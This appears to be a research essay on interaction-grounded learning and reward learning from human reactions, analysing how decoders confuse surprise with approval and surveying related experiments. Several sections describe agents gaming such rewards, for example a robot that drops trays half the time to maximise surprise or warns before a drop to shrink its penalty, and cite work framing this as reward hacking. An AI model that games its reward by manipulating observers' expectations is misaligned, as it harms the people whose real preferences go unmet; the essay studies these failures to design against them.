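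*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from adapting the method to a commercial service that recommends images to hundreds of millions of people, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. With success and failure as the only hidden states, the method produced 34% more dislikes and 5% fewer likes than the company's existing system. Maghakian and colleagues explain that people ignore most of what they see, so a strong negative reaction can be as hard to produce as a strong positive one.

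They then added a third state for dissatisfaction, along with a "definitely negative" signal that never follows satisfaction and sometimes follows dissatisfaction. In a simulation based on Facebook posts, this signal was the angry emoji. On the image service, the new version did about as well as the existing system, with no clear increase in dislikes. For a robot, a shout of "stop" might serve the same purpose, although this amounts to asking people for some labels. It also wouldn't deal with harmless surprises, because the method counts any strong reaction as success unless the negative signal accompanies it. A gasp from an observer who did not mind the kitchen step would still earn a reward.

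### Letting reactions depend on the action

Later versions weaken the assumption that feedback depends only on the reward, but every version needs some assumptions. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, point out that feedback might only repeat the context and the action. Two tasks with different rewards would then produce the same data, so a method that succeeded in one would fail in the other.

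Their version lets the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward:

x ⊥ y | a, r

They describe a person who thinks of a number while a computer tries to guess it from brain activity. When the computer displays its guess, the brain's response reflects both the sight of that number and the recognition that it is right or wrong. E2G can fail badly with such feedback. In one of their examples, the feedback is the number of the guess, plus one if the guess is right, with ten wrapping round to zero. Correct guesses then score zero with every decoder. A policy that always guesses 1 scores 0.8 with a decoder that merely detects 1s. (The paper uses a decoder that detects 2s and gives a score of 0.9, which appears to be a slip, but the conclusion holds.)

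For each action separately, the new method looks for a prediction based on the context and a decoder based on the feedback that rise and fall together. This separates successes from failures but doesn't show which is which. To identify them, the designer must know, for each action, a baseline policy under which that action succeeds clearly less than half the time, or clearly more. In a simulation of the guessing game based on real brain scans, with three possible numbers, the original method stayed at about 33%, which is chance. The new method reached 89% with little noise and 64% with more noise.

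This version would not misinterpret the gasp, because the observer gasps on every kitchen trip and the method ignores reactions that don't vary within a route. The method also allows the observer to expect more from the hallway than from the kitchen, as long as that expectation is the same in every context.

This condition is hard to meet because the method learns from differences in context that affect success. Suppose the robot usually delivers the cup when the hallway floor is dry and usually drops it when the floor is wet. The method needs such a difference, but an observer who also sees that the floor is wet will expect a failure and react less strongly when it happens. The reaction then depends on the context, which violates the assumption. The method is safer if the robot has information about its chances of success that the observer lacks. The guessing game largely avoids the problem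 because the person cannot predict the guess.

### Letting reactions depend on the person

The version by Maghakian and colleagues lets feedback depend on the context instead, as long as it does not depend on the action once we know the context and the reward:

y ⊥ a | x, r

The context can include who is reacting. In one simulation, 100 users responded with 100 different words, and half the users gave the words the opposite meaning from the other half. The software sorted the users and the words into the correct groups. In principle, it could learn that a startle from the robot's confident observer means failure and a startle from the doubtful one means success.

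To find the reward, the software predicts the action from the context and the feedback. Feedback can improve this prediction only through the reward, because it has no other connection to the action. If feedback more than doubles the probability of an action, the software classifies the person as not indifferent. With ten equally likely routes and an observer who smiles only at deliveries, a smile raises the probability of the hallway route from 10% to 64%, well above the 20% threshold.

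If only the kitchen step caused a gasp, hearing one would raise the probability of the kitchen to 100%, so the software would take the gasp for success. Maghakian and colleagues note that rarity alone does not trigger the detector, but this gasp is also closely tied to one action. This version therefore allows expectations that the observer had before the robot acted, but not ones that change when the robot turns towards the kitchen.

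*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same assumption and gives the first proof that a method of this kind approaches the best policy. It replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual slope, because a small estimation error near the threshold could turn a failure into a success. When the probabilities are exact, the estimated reward never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action. In the example, a smile makes the kitchen only 36% likely, which is too low for the method to assign any reward, so it undervalues the kitchen but still chooses the hallway.

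None of these versions allows an expectation that depends freely on both the context and the action. Maghakian and colleagues call that case intractable, though they think a restricted form might be solvable.

### Searching for independence

Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, keep the original assumption and use it to find the decoder. They work with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If R is the decoded reward, the software minimizes

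I(y; x, a | R) - β × I(x, a; R)

The first term is the information the reaction still carries about the context and action once R is known. The second term, weighted by β, rewards decoders whose output depends on the context and action.

If the decoder uses only the reaction, learning without labels amounts to choosing the grouping of reactions that shares the most information with the context and action. That grouping may not separate pleased reactions from displeased ones. With the gasping observer and random routes, whether the observer smiles shares 0.44 bits with the choice of route, and whether the observer gasps shares 0.47. Treating smiles and gasps as the same signal shares the most, at 0.65 bits. A decoder that did this would score the kitchen at 1.0 and the hallway at 0.9, so the robot would again take the kitchen.

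Hu and colleagues tested their method on the digit task with some of the feedback pictures replaced. Accuracy fell from 81.6% without replacements to 65.2% when a tenth of the pictures depended on the context and action as well as the reward. Their method did better than E2G in every test with replacements, but its results varied widely between runs. This is some evidence that the method can cope with occasional reactions of the wrong kind, but an observer's expectations could affect every reaction.

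Hu and colleagues gave the decoder the context and action as additional inputs, which might have helped it account for expectations, but accuracy without replacements dropped to 62.5%. They leave relaxing the assumption to future work.

### Tasks with several steps

In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extend the method to tasks where the learner takes several actions and receives feedback only at the end. They also cite 2025 work by Xu and others on feedback in ordinary language. The guarantees in that work assume access to a reliable way to verify the signals.

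In their version, the reaction may depend on the context, the reward and the final situation, in which the learner takes its last action. The last action and the steps before it may affect the reaction only through these three. This allows some of the expectations that caused trouble earlier. If the robot first enters the hallway and then chooses how to hand over the cup, the observer can be more hopeful in the hallway than in the kitchen, because the robot's location is part of the final situation.

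The method also needs the last action to affect the chance of success. If every way of handing over the cup in the hallway is equally likely to succeed, the reactions contain no information about how good it is to be there. Zhang and colleagues require the designer to know the chance of success in such situations and assume that it is the same in all of them. A designer can reasonably set it to zero for the failures they have in mind, such as a chatbot that can only reply "I don't know". In the hallway example, however, the designer would have to supply the success rate that the robot was supposed to learn.

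In a simulated three-step task where feedback meant the opposite in some contexts, the learner's success rate approached 0.70, close to the best possible 0.729. In a test based on about 3,700 restaurant and film bookings, it reached 0.95 out of 1. Neither test included people whose expectations could change during the test.

Such changes would be common with a robot. An observer who watched it nearly drop the cup twice will be more relieved by the delivery than one who saw a smooth trip, even if the robot ends up in the same place. The assumption rules this out unless the description of the final situation includes the near misses. Zhang and colleagues leave reactions during the task, such as a gasp at the first near miss, to future work.

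## What an agent learns when surprise counts as reward or penalty

A decoder can mistake surprise for approval or disapproval whether or not it learned from labels. The mistake starts to matter when an agent trains on the decoder's output. The effect on the agent depends on which actions it can take, what the observer has learned to expect from each, and what other rewards the agent receives.

### Three ways to carry a tray

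Suppose the household robot can carry a tray of glasses with both hands, with one hand or on its fingertips. Success is worth +1 and failure -1. The observer can see which grip the robot is using and has watched for long enough to know how often each one works. If p is the probability of success, the observer expects a reward of 2p - 1. A success then gives a prediction error of size 2(1 - p) and a failure gives one of size 2p, so the average size is

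p × 2(1 - p) + (1 - p) × 2p = 4p(1 - p)

| Grip | Chance of success | Expected reward | Average size of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands | 0.95 | +0.9 | 0.19 |
| One hand | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fingertips | 0.05 | -0.9 | 0.19 |

If the decoder treats surprise as approval, the robot learns to use one hand and drops half the trays. If the decoder treats surprise as disapproval, the robot avoids the one-handed grip but learns no preference between both hands and fingertips, because each brings an average penalty of 0.19. Chance events early in training could decide whether it ends up delivering nearly every tray or dropping nearly every one. Surprisal gives the same ranking, with averages of 0.29 bits for both hands, 1 bit for one hand and 0.29 bits for fingertips.

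### How strong the surprise has to be

Most reactions probably carry some information about value too. Suppose the decoded reward is r + c × |d|, where r is the true reward and c is positive if surprise counts as approval and negative if it counts as disapproval. The average decoded rewards are then:

| Weight of surprise c | Both hands | One hand | Fingertips |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 1.09 | 1.00 | -0.71 |
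| +1.5 | 1.19 | 1.50 | -0.62 |
| -1.0 | 0.71 | -1.00 | -1.09 |
| -1.5 | 0.62 | -1.50 | -1.19 |

The agent switches from both hands to one hand when c exceeds 0.9/0.81, about 1.11. In general, it switches when c exceeds the difference in expected reward divided by the difference in average surprise.

When c is negative, the robot always ranks the two-handed grip first, but when c is below -1.11, it also ranks the fingertip grip above the one-handed grip. If one of its arms then broke and only those two grips remained, it would use its fingertips and drop 19 trays in 20 rather than use one hand and drop half.

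A robot with finer control would go wrong at a lower value of c. If it could adjust its grip to get any success rate p, the decoded reward would be highest at p = 1/2 + 1/(4c) for any c above 0.5. When c is 1, this robot would get the most decoded reward by dropping one tray in four, while a robot limited to the three grips in the table would still choose correctly.

The threshold of 1.11 stays the same if the stakes change. Surprisal does not depend on the stakes, so it can more easily dominate when they are low. If success and failure were worth only +0.1 and -0.1, a reward of 0.13 per bit of surprisal would be enough to make the robot switch to one hand.

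### When the observer gets used to the robot

An observer who has never seen the robot might give every grip a 50% chance of success. All three grips then produce an average error of size 1. As the observer learns, the average error falls towards 0.19 for the two-handed and fingertip grips. For the one-handed grip, which succeeds half the time, it stays at 1 whatever the observer expects. A robot rewarded for surprise therefore has no preference at first, but gradually comes to prefer the one-handed grip as the observer learns to predict the other two.

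If surprise is a penalty, the robot may get stuck with whatever it tried first. Suppose it starts with fingertips, and after each trip the observer's estimate moves by 0.16 of the error, the average rate that Blain and Rutledge found in people who bet on races. After ten trips, the observer gives fingertips about a 13% chance of success, and the average penalty has fallen from 1.00 to 0.33. Trying both hands for the first time would raise it to 1.00, or to 1.67 if the observer now expects the same 13% from anything the robot does. The penalty for this better method is largest on the first try and would shrink if the robot persisted, but the robot's reward gives it no reason to persist.

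People seem to get used to errors. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), 42 people directed a "trainee robot", played by a human actor, to put clothes into baskets. For 26 of them, the actor deliberately got six of the twelve items wrong. Reactions usually weakened from the first error to the last, though Barnard and colleagues judged this by watching the videos and did not measure facial movements. One participant laughed, smiled and bent towards the actor after the first mistake, but only smiled and said "ok" after the fourth.

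*REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) used software to measure how much people's faces moved as 72 players each played six rounds of a video game with a small robot. In the third and fourth rounds, the robot crossed to the player's side three times to help. Players' faces moved more on the first of these visits than on the last, although the robot was doing much the same thing. Their faces moved even less in the final two rounds, but the robot then came only once, at the end, so the players may have been responding to worse help. In a second experiment, with a robot photographer, expressiveness fell only slightly over the session.

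Reactions can also grow stronger as failures repeat. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025), 26 people talked to a robot that failed three times in a row, and their reactions grew from confusion to visible frustration. Detectors trained on one person's reactions to all the errors were 93.5% accurate on average, while those trained only on the first error were 74% accurate on the later ones. Part of this gap may come from splitting the video frames at random, which let the first kind of detector train on frames right next to its test frames. Children in *Calling for Backup* (2026) increasingly turned away from a robot that kept failing to understand them, so a camera would have captured less of whatever they felt. Surprise and annoyance may well change in opposite directions as failures repeat. Either way, the same failure produces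 a different reaction later, and a decoder with a fixed interpretation gives it a different reward.

People also react when an error they expected does not happen. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks, and 49 people used it. Seven returned on their own initiative. Three of those had seen the robot fail at a step and reacted when it later got that step right, for example by leaning in, smiling and giving a thumbs up. Leaning in and smiling were also among the most common reactions to the robot's errors. A detector trained on first visits might therefore have mistaken these reactions for signs of an error, as the detector for the pasta-unpacking arm did when the arm worked again. Three people is a small sample, but they were using the robot in an everyday setting.

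### Working on the observer's expectations

The decoded reward depends on what the observer expects, so an agent can raise the reward by changing that expectation. A robot penalized for surprise could sound a warning before it drops a tray of glasses. The observer would no longer be startled, so the penalty would shrink, but the glasses would still break.

A robot rewarded for surprise could exploit an observer who has a single expectation for everything it does. By alternating between using both hands and using its fingertips, it would produce an average error of about 1.07, slightly more than the coin flip, at least until the observer noticed the pattern.

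Even a decoder that recovered the signed error perfectly would leave a problem if the software added the errors up as rewards. Suppose the observer's expectation of the robot moves after every trip by a fraction α of the error. Each error then equals the change in expectation divided by α, and all the intermediate changes cancel:

sum of d = (final expectation - first expectation) / α

For a fixed learning rate α, the total surprise reward depends only on where the expectation starts and ends. If α is 0.16 and the expectation starts at 0, a robot that delivers 100 trays in a row collects about 6.25. A robot that drops the first 80 and delivers the last 20 collects about 5.87. With a true reward of +1 per delivery and -1 per drop, their totals would be +100 and -60. Unless the robot discounts later rewards, it has almost no incentive to do well before the end.

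### Agents trained on their own surprise

Much more research exists on agents whose reward comes from surprise in their own predictive models. These models are only an analogy for a human observer, since they predict images or game states and have no preferences about them. But the research does show how reinforcement learning agents behave when their reward depends on surprise.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games, with the surprisal of each new observation as the only reward. With one way of representing the images, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a player knocks out bricks with a ball, the patterns of bricks became harder to predict as the game went on, and losing returned the agent to a familiar starting screen,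 so seeking surprise also kept it alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and progress go together in games because designers build them that way. In some games where the two did not go together, the curious agent did worse than a random one.

They also tested the noisy-TV problem, a well-known thought experiment. Even a perfect model cannot predict a truly random event, so its average surprisal never falls below the event's entropy. The one-handed grip has the same property. The test used a nine-room maze with a reward of +1 for reaching the last room. Agents without curiosity never found that room, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

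A person would lose interest in a random television, and would probably stop reacting to the robot's gambles with trays after watching for an hour, even though each result remained unpredictable. An agent rewarded for surprise may therefore be less drawn to randomness when the surprise is that of human observers than when it comes from the agent's own model, at least over long periods.

Researchers have known about this problem since 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution was to reward the agent when its prediction errors shrink over time, because errors about pure noise never do. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) takes a related approach and tests it on a grid where half the cells show random patterns. With Schmidhuber's first version of curiosity, the agent's model ended with an average error of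 7.11 on the predictable cells, about the same as the error that training cannot remove on the random cells, which was 7.07.

Rewarding the robot when the observer becomes less surprised would also remove the advantage of the one-handed grip. But the robot would earn as much reward for teaching the observer that it always drops trays as for teaching them that it never does, because both lessons reduce the observer's surprise.

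*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing what the designer intended. It suggests using the prediction error as the potential in potential-based shaping. The agent would then receive reward when the error rises and lose it when the error falls, so turning to the television and away again would bring no lasting gain in reward.

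*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) instead rewarded agents for reaching states that were probable given what they had already seen in that attempt. With no other reward, an agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, because unpredictable pieces fill the board unless the player clears them. Simulated humanoids learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff, whereas agents that sought novelty jumped off.

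These successes depend on an unstable environment, where surprising things happen unless the agent prevents them. Berseth and colleagues point out that an agent in a static environment may find a trivial way to avoid surprise, and they expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games. A tidy living room is closer to the static case, because a robot there will rarely startle anyone if it stays on its charger.

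Their agents also had an incentive to shape their own expectations. Because the model of what is probable was updated after every step, an agent could accept surprises early on to make later states more predictable. In a simulated haunted house, agents given some help with exploration searched unfamiliar places for doors to reach a quiet room. The initial expectations also affected behaviour. When the researchers started the Tetris model with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent tried to build a checkerboard. A robot penalized for surprising its owner might likewise reproduce whatever the owner expected at the start, good or bad.

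### The same action, praised and then punished

Deliberate feedback also depends on what people have come to expect. In an experiment reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, workers gave feedback on a slider from punishment (-50) to praise (+50).

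The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In its first two attempts, it either walked through the green squares, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route. In the third attempt, every dog took the safe but slow route. The researchers compared the feedback on its first step:

| Behaviour in the first two attempts | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (through the green squares) | +9.8 | +24 |
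| Acceptable (safe but slow) | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good (best route) | -10.8 | -18 |

Workers praised the same step after bad behaviour and punished it after acceptable or good behaviour. This pattern resembles a signed prediction error more than a rating of the step itself, but it differs somewhat from the prediction error in the earlier examples. An observer who fully expected the slow route should have rated it about zero, yet workers who had seen it twice gave it the lowest ratings. They may have been punishing the lack of progress.

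The paper also describes a case where weaker feedback undid what a robot had learned. The trainer used TAMER, an older method that learns to predict a person's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first gave many quick rewards for staying, then trained it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed and received a single reward, but then it drove forward. One reward was much less than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying until it fell below the prediction for driving forward.

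The trainer was one of the researchers and set up the situation to expose this weakness. But an observer whose pleasure fades with familiarity could trigger it without meaning to. The robot would abandon the right behaviour despite a positive reaction, because the reaction was smaller than before.

COACH, the paper's proposed method, does not have this weakness, because any positive feedback makes an action more likely. Its average update is also correct with a lagging observer, provided the feedback equals the action's value minus a number that depends only on the situation. So an observer can be too hopeful or too gloomy about the robot in general without misleading it. The update is no longer guaranteed to be correct if the observer has a separate expectation for each grip, as in the tray example, where the average signed error is zero for all three grips.

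### A reward learned from drivers' pulses

The experiment closest to a direct test used arousal instead of surprise. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) had four people drive a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each while a sensor on one finger recorded their pulse. The pulse wave shrinks in height when a person is startled, fearful or anxious. A neural network learned to predict this height from the view through the windscreen, and predicted the strongest stress near walls and in tight turns.

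They then trained a driving agent with the reward

λ × task reward + (1 - λ) × predicted pulse height

where the task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal, with a penalty of -10 for a collision. An agent with a low λ, and so little task reward, became very cautious and made only small movements. That is what the analogy with surprise-minimising agents would suggest: the easiest way to avoid stress is to do hardly anything. A λ of about 0.25 gave the best balance. The agent also did better with the predicted pulse than with a reward based on its distance from the nearest wall, so the network had learned something useful about driving.

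The maze had walls but nothing pleasantly exciting, so stress was a reasonable guide to danger there. The experiment does not show how the agent would treat a thrilling but safe stretch of road. The reward could not fade during training because the network was already fixed, but this also means that the reward still reflects what the drivers expected on the day of the recording.

No published experiment seems to have shown the whole failure, in which an agent trained on people's reactions to novelty learns to do something those people do not want. The coffee robot did not learn from its customers, and the robot that abandoned the ball received deliberate button presses. The argument for the failure relies on the arithmetic and on evidence for separate parts of the failure.

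### When a task reward limits the damage

Engineers can object that robots wouldn't be trained on reactions alone, since many systems that use brain signals add them to a task reward, and the weight can be small. In five games where points were rare, Burda and colleagues gave curiosity a weight of 0.01 and the game's own score a weight of 1, and the agent did better in four of them. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), which applies the method of Berseth and colleagues to energy pricing, found that a weight of about 0.12 worked best, and energy use became steadier.

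For a single choice, the reply is easy to make precise. Suppose the agent maximizes T + w × S, where T is the expected task reward, S is the average surprise and w is positive. If it picks some action over the one that is best for the task, the extra surprise must make up for the lost task reward:

lost task reward ≤ w × (highest S - lowest S)

For the three grips, S ranges from 0.19 to 1.00. With w = 0.01, the robot can lose at most 0.0081, far less than the 0.9 difference between using both hands and using one. The same limit holds if surprise counts as a penalty.

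Even a small reward for surprise can add up over many steps. If a robot gets +1 for finishing a job but could spend 1,000 steps causing surprise instead, it could earn as much as 8.1 more from surprise at a weight of 0.01, and it might never finish. A small weight is therefore safe only if the weight times the total surprise an agent can accumulate over the task is less than the task reward it would give up. A weight that shrinks towards zero eventually meets this condition. McDuff and Kapoor tried this by giving the predicted pulse a share of 1/N in the Nth attempt, and their agent learned to avoid collisions sooner than with a constant weight.

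The task reward must also cover what the observer cares about. Berseth and colleagues expect a surprise penalty to help when the task reward already favours avoiding unpredictable situations, such as falls. They also suggest that penalizing unusual behaviour might limit the harm from a badly specified task reward. This is plausible if the usual behaviour is acceptable.

But when two actions earn the same task reward, the size of the weight on surprise makes no difference, because even a tiny weight decides between them. Suppose the robot earns +1 for every tray it delivers intact, whether it puts the tray on the table or on the piano. The owner hates having the tray on the piano but has come to expect it there, so finding it on the table would now be a surprise. With a surprise penalty of any size, 0.01 or 0.0001, the robot keeps using the piano. The main reason to consult the owner's reactions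 is to settle choices like this one, which the task reward leaves open.

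## Ways to separate evaluation from surprise

To learn from the owner's reactions whether the tray belongs on the table or the piano, the decoder has to distinguish what the owner dislikes from what the owner did not expect. Designers can change the calibration session, measure the observer's expectations, record several reactions at once or ask the observer directly. Researchers have tested some of these methods much more than others.

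### Balanced calibration

A typical calibration session consists mostly of expected successes and unexpected failures. A balanced one would also include unexpected successes and expected failures, so that surprise no longer predicts which actions were wrong.

Suppose an observer watches a robot arm carry a ball to a point midway between two boxes. The arm pauses, then drops the ball into one of them. One box wins the observer a dollar and the other loses a dollar. The boxes swap roles between blocks, so neither the arm's movement nor the direction of the observer's gaze gives away a success. A lamp shows which of two programs controls the arm. With the white lamp on, the arm picks the winning box 80% of the time, and with the blue lamp on, 20% of the time. Observers who have learned this expect +0.6 under the white lamp and -0.6 under the blue one. With 100 trials of each program, the design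 gives:

| Case | Trials | Output if the decoder tracks value | Output if it tracks d | Output if it tracks the size of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 80 | +1 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unexpected success | 20 | +1 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected failure | 80 | -1 | -0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unexpected failure | 20 | -1 | -1.6 | 1.6 |

Evaluation can be separated from surprise by measuring how much higher the decoder scores successes than failures, separately for expected and unexpected outcomes, in people whose data were not used to build it. If the decoder tracks value, this margin is the same for both kinds of outcome. If it tracks d, the margin is four times as large for unexpected outcomes. If it tracks only the size of d, the margin is zero for both.

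On some trials, the arm should also stop at the midpoint while the observer states the chance of a win, because the design fails if people ignore the lamp. Collecting the data is also slow. At ten seconds a trial, a session of over half an hour yields only 20 unexpected successes, and showing that two noisy margins are equal takes far more data than showing that one exists. Balancing can't add information that the reaction lacks, so if the reaction carries only surprise, the decoder will drop to chance, which is worth knowing before anyone connects the decoder to a robot.

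Albrecht and Bellebaum came close to this design with a new version of the shell game, in which 33 observers watched a fictitious player who chose correctly half the time. The researchers misled the player in some blocks. In half of the trials, they also moved the shells more than three times as fast, and they told observers that the player would have to guess more often when the shells moved quickly. Some trials stopped before the choice so that observers could predict it.

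A negative brain response at about 160 milliseconds was larger the less people expected the choice, whether it was right or wrong. Another, at about 335 milliseconds, was larger for wrong choices, but only in the fast trials. The researchers had predicted that expectation would affect the later response and examined the earlier one after inspecting the recordings, so the result for the earlier response needs replication. *Slip or fallacy?*, from the same laboratory, suggests that expectations may completely explain earlier differences between responses to other people's right and wrong actions.

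In the avatar experiment by Pezzetta and colleagues, common misses still drew the early dip, which is evidence against so strong a conclusion. The shell-game observers also had no stake in whether the player chose correctly, unlike an owner who wants a cup to stay intact. The shell-game experiment therefore separates expectation from correctness but provides little evidence about value.

In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, people observing automated algorithms showed a larger late positive response to errors by a reliable algorithm than to errors by an unreliable one. A decoder that relied on this response would penalize a reliable robot more heavily than an unreliable one for the same mistake.

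### Putting expectation into the regression

Balancing removes the link between surprise and value during calibration, but the four cases will not stay balanced at home. The designer can instead estimate what the observer expected on each occasion and include that estimate in the analysis. Hoy and colleagues did this by modelling each person's chance of winning. Albrecht and Bellebaum used the answers from the interrupted trials. A household robot could record what its owner has seen it do and update its estimate of the owner's expectations after every trip.

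Any such estimate contains errors, and these let surprise back in. Suppose a reaction reflects surprise and nothing else, and surprise has a correlation of c with failure. The designer regresses the reaction on failure and on measured surprise, of which a share ρ of the variance is real and the rest is random error. If all quantities have the same spread, then unlimited data will give failure a weight of

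c × (1 - ρ) / (1 - c² × ρ)

although its true weight is zero. With c = 0.6 and ρ = 0.7, this is 0.24. The designer would conclude that the reaction expresses some disapproval when it expresses none. More data makes the conclusion look firmer, because the error bars shrink around the wrong number. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false positives of this kind can approach 100% when samples are large and reliability is moderate.

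Better measurement reduces the false weight, which falls to 0.09 at ρ = 0.9. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* shows that an artefact had led some work to suggest that the benefit of controlling for a variable might not rise steadily with the reliability of its measurement. Westfall and Yarkoni also review structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error and correct for it. These models require some information about how unreliable the measure is, which the designer can get, for example, by asking about the same expectation in two ways.

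What the designer asks matters too. In *Do Rare Stimuli Evoke Large P3s by Being Unexpected?*, people predicted whether a frequent or a rare stimulus would come next. The average P3 between 300 and 500 milliseconds was:

| Stimulus | Person had predicted the frequent one | Person had predicted the rare one |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 12.7 microvolts | 20.6 microvolts |
| Rare | 24.4 microvolts | 25.8 microvolts |

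Rare stimuli evoked a large P3 even when people had correctly predicted them. A regression that measured expectation only by people's stated predictions would leave much of the effect of rarity in the data. People may have named the rare stimulus while still thinking it unlikely, so asking for a probability would be safer than asking for a guess.

The opposite mistake is to remove too much. Suppose the hallway now succeeds 95% of the time and the kitchen 5%, and the observer knows this, so m is +0.9 for the hallway and -0.9 for the kitchen. Suppose also that the reaction equals the reward exactly. To remove the effect of expectation, the designer fits a line that predicts the reaction from m and keeps what is left over. When the observer's expectations are accurate, the best prediction of the reward is m itself, so only the signed prediction error remains, which averages zero for both routes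 and no longer measures their value.

The designer can avoid this by fitting reward and expectation together during calibration, when the rewards are known:

reaction = a × r + b × m

In use, the decoder recovers the reward as (reaction - b × m) / a. The estimate of a is correct on average, but its precision depends on the part of r that m does not predict. With these two routes, that part is only 19% of the variance, so reaching a given precision takes about five times as many trials as it would if reward and expectation were unrelated. In the experiment with the lamps, it is 64%, and the designer needs only about 1.6 times as many. If m predicted r perfectly, no number of trials would be enough to estimate a.

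### Combining channels

A second kind of reaction can sometimes supply what the first lacks. Suppose two channels, such as a brain response and pupil width, both mix the signed error with its size:

y₁ = a₁ × d + b₁ × |d|

y₂ = a₂ × d + b₂ × |d|

If the weights are known, multiplying the first equation by b₂ and the second by b₁ and then subtracting removes |d|, which leaves

d = (b₂ × y₁ - b₁ × y₂) / (a₁ × b₂ - a₂ × b₁)

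Take the channel that could not distinguish an unexpected failure from a mild success, with a₁ = 0.5 and b₁ = 1. It gave 0.9 both for d = -1.8 and for d = +0.6. Now add a channel with a₂ = 0.2 and b₂ = 2, which responds almost entirely to surprise:

| True d | y₁ | y₂ | Recovered d |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1.8 | 0.9 | 3.24 | (1.8 - 3.24) / 0.8 = -1.8 |
| +0.6 | 0.9 | 1.32 | (1.8 - 1.32) / 0.8 = +0.6 |

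The second channel helps because it shows how much of the first channel's reading is surprise, though on its own it would be useless for telling good from bad.

The channels must differ in the ratio of their two weights. If a₂ were 1, the second channel would always be exactly twice the first, and the denominator would be zero. Nearly equal ratios make the estimate very sensitive to error. With a₂ = 0.9, the denominator is 0.1, and an error of 0.1 in y₁ shifts the recovered d by 2, which is more than the gap between an unexpected failure and no surprise. With a₂ = 0.2, the same error shifts it by 0.25. Pairing two sensitive measures of surprise therefore gives a poor estimate of d, even if each works well on its own.

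The designer can also check the recovered d by solving the equations for |d| instead. This gives (a₁ × y₂ - a₂ × y₁) / (a₁ × b₂ - a₂ × b₁), which should match the size of the recovered d. Suppose the robot carries a hot pan past a child without incident, and the observer's tension raises y₂ by 1 while y₁ stays at zero. The formula for d gives -1.25, which indicates a bad surprise even though none occurred. The formula for |d| gives 0.625 instead of 1.25, so the designer can tell that something other than d affected the reaction.

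To separate signed error, surprise, arousal and confusion by how strongly each channel weights them, a designer needs at least four channels, and no channel's set of weights may be a combination of the others'. Alpha and beta brain rhythms are candidates. Poole and Lee cite work by Myrden and Chau that links attention to the alpha rhythm at the back of the head, and frustration to both that rhythm and the faster beta rhythm at the front. The beta rhythm might therefore help to distinguish a frustrated observer from an attentive one.

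All this assumes known weights, which someone has to estimate from a calibration session like the one with the lamps. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated measurements, cannot replace that session because the correlations do not determine what the quantities are. As with the brain's response to feedback, one factor for good surprises and one for bad would fit the readings exactly as well as d and |d|. Even if the designer insists on uncorrelated factors, rotating the pair through any angle leaves the fit unchanged, and a half-turn reverses the sign of both, so that approval becomes disapproval.

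Independent component analysis can often determine the rotation when the hidden quantities vary independently. Albrecht and Bellebaum used it to remove blinks from their recordings. Independence is a reasonable assumption for blinks and brain responses, but not for d and |d|, because d completely determines |d|.

Researchers have combined channels mainly to detect errors better. Error detectors usually rely on brain activity alone, so Wimmer, Weidinger and colleagues, in *Neural and Pupillometric Correlates of Error Perception*, recorded both EEG and pupil responses from 19 people during a virtual-reality navigation task. Additional channels may well make a detector more accurate, but when the errors in a session are surprising, accuracy doesn't show that the detector can distinguish error from surprise.

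### A few explicit ratings

Even a clean hidden factor comes without a sign or a unit. A few ratings from the observer can supply both. Suppose the software has found a factor that reads -0.4 for a delivered cup and 0.6 for a broken one, and the owner rates these outcomes +1 and -1. Then

reward = -2 × factor + 0.2

and the software can apply the same line to outcomes that the owner never rated. With two factors in an unknown rotation, three ratings are enough if the readings are noiseless and do not lie on one line. If only the sign is in doubt and each rating points the right way nine times in ten, a majority of five ratings is wrong less than 1% of the time.

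Which outcomes an owner rates matters more than how many. If the owner rates only expected successes and unexpected failures, a pure surprise factor fits the ratings perfectly. The ratings should therefore include at least one unexpected success and one expected failure.

The wording of the question also matters. People who trained a virtual dog praised or punished the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before, so answers to a question such as "Did I do well?" may still depend on expectations. This is less likely if the question asks how good the result is for the owner compared with a fixed reference, such as an untouched kitchen.

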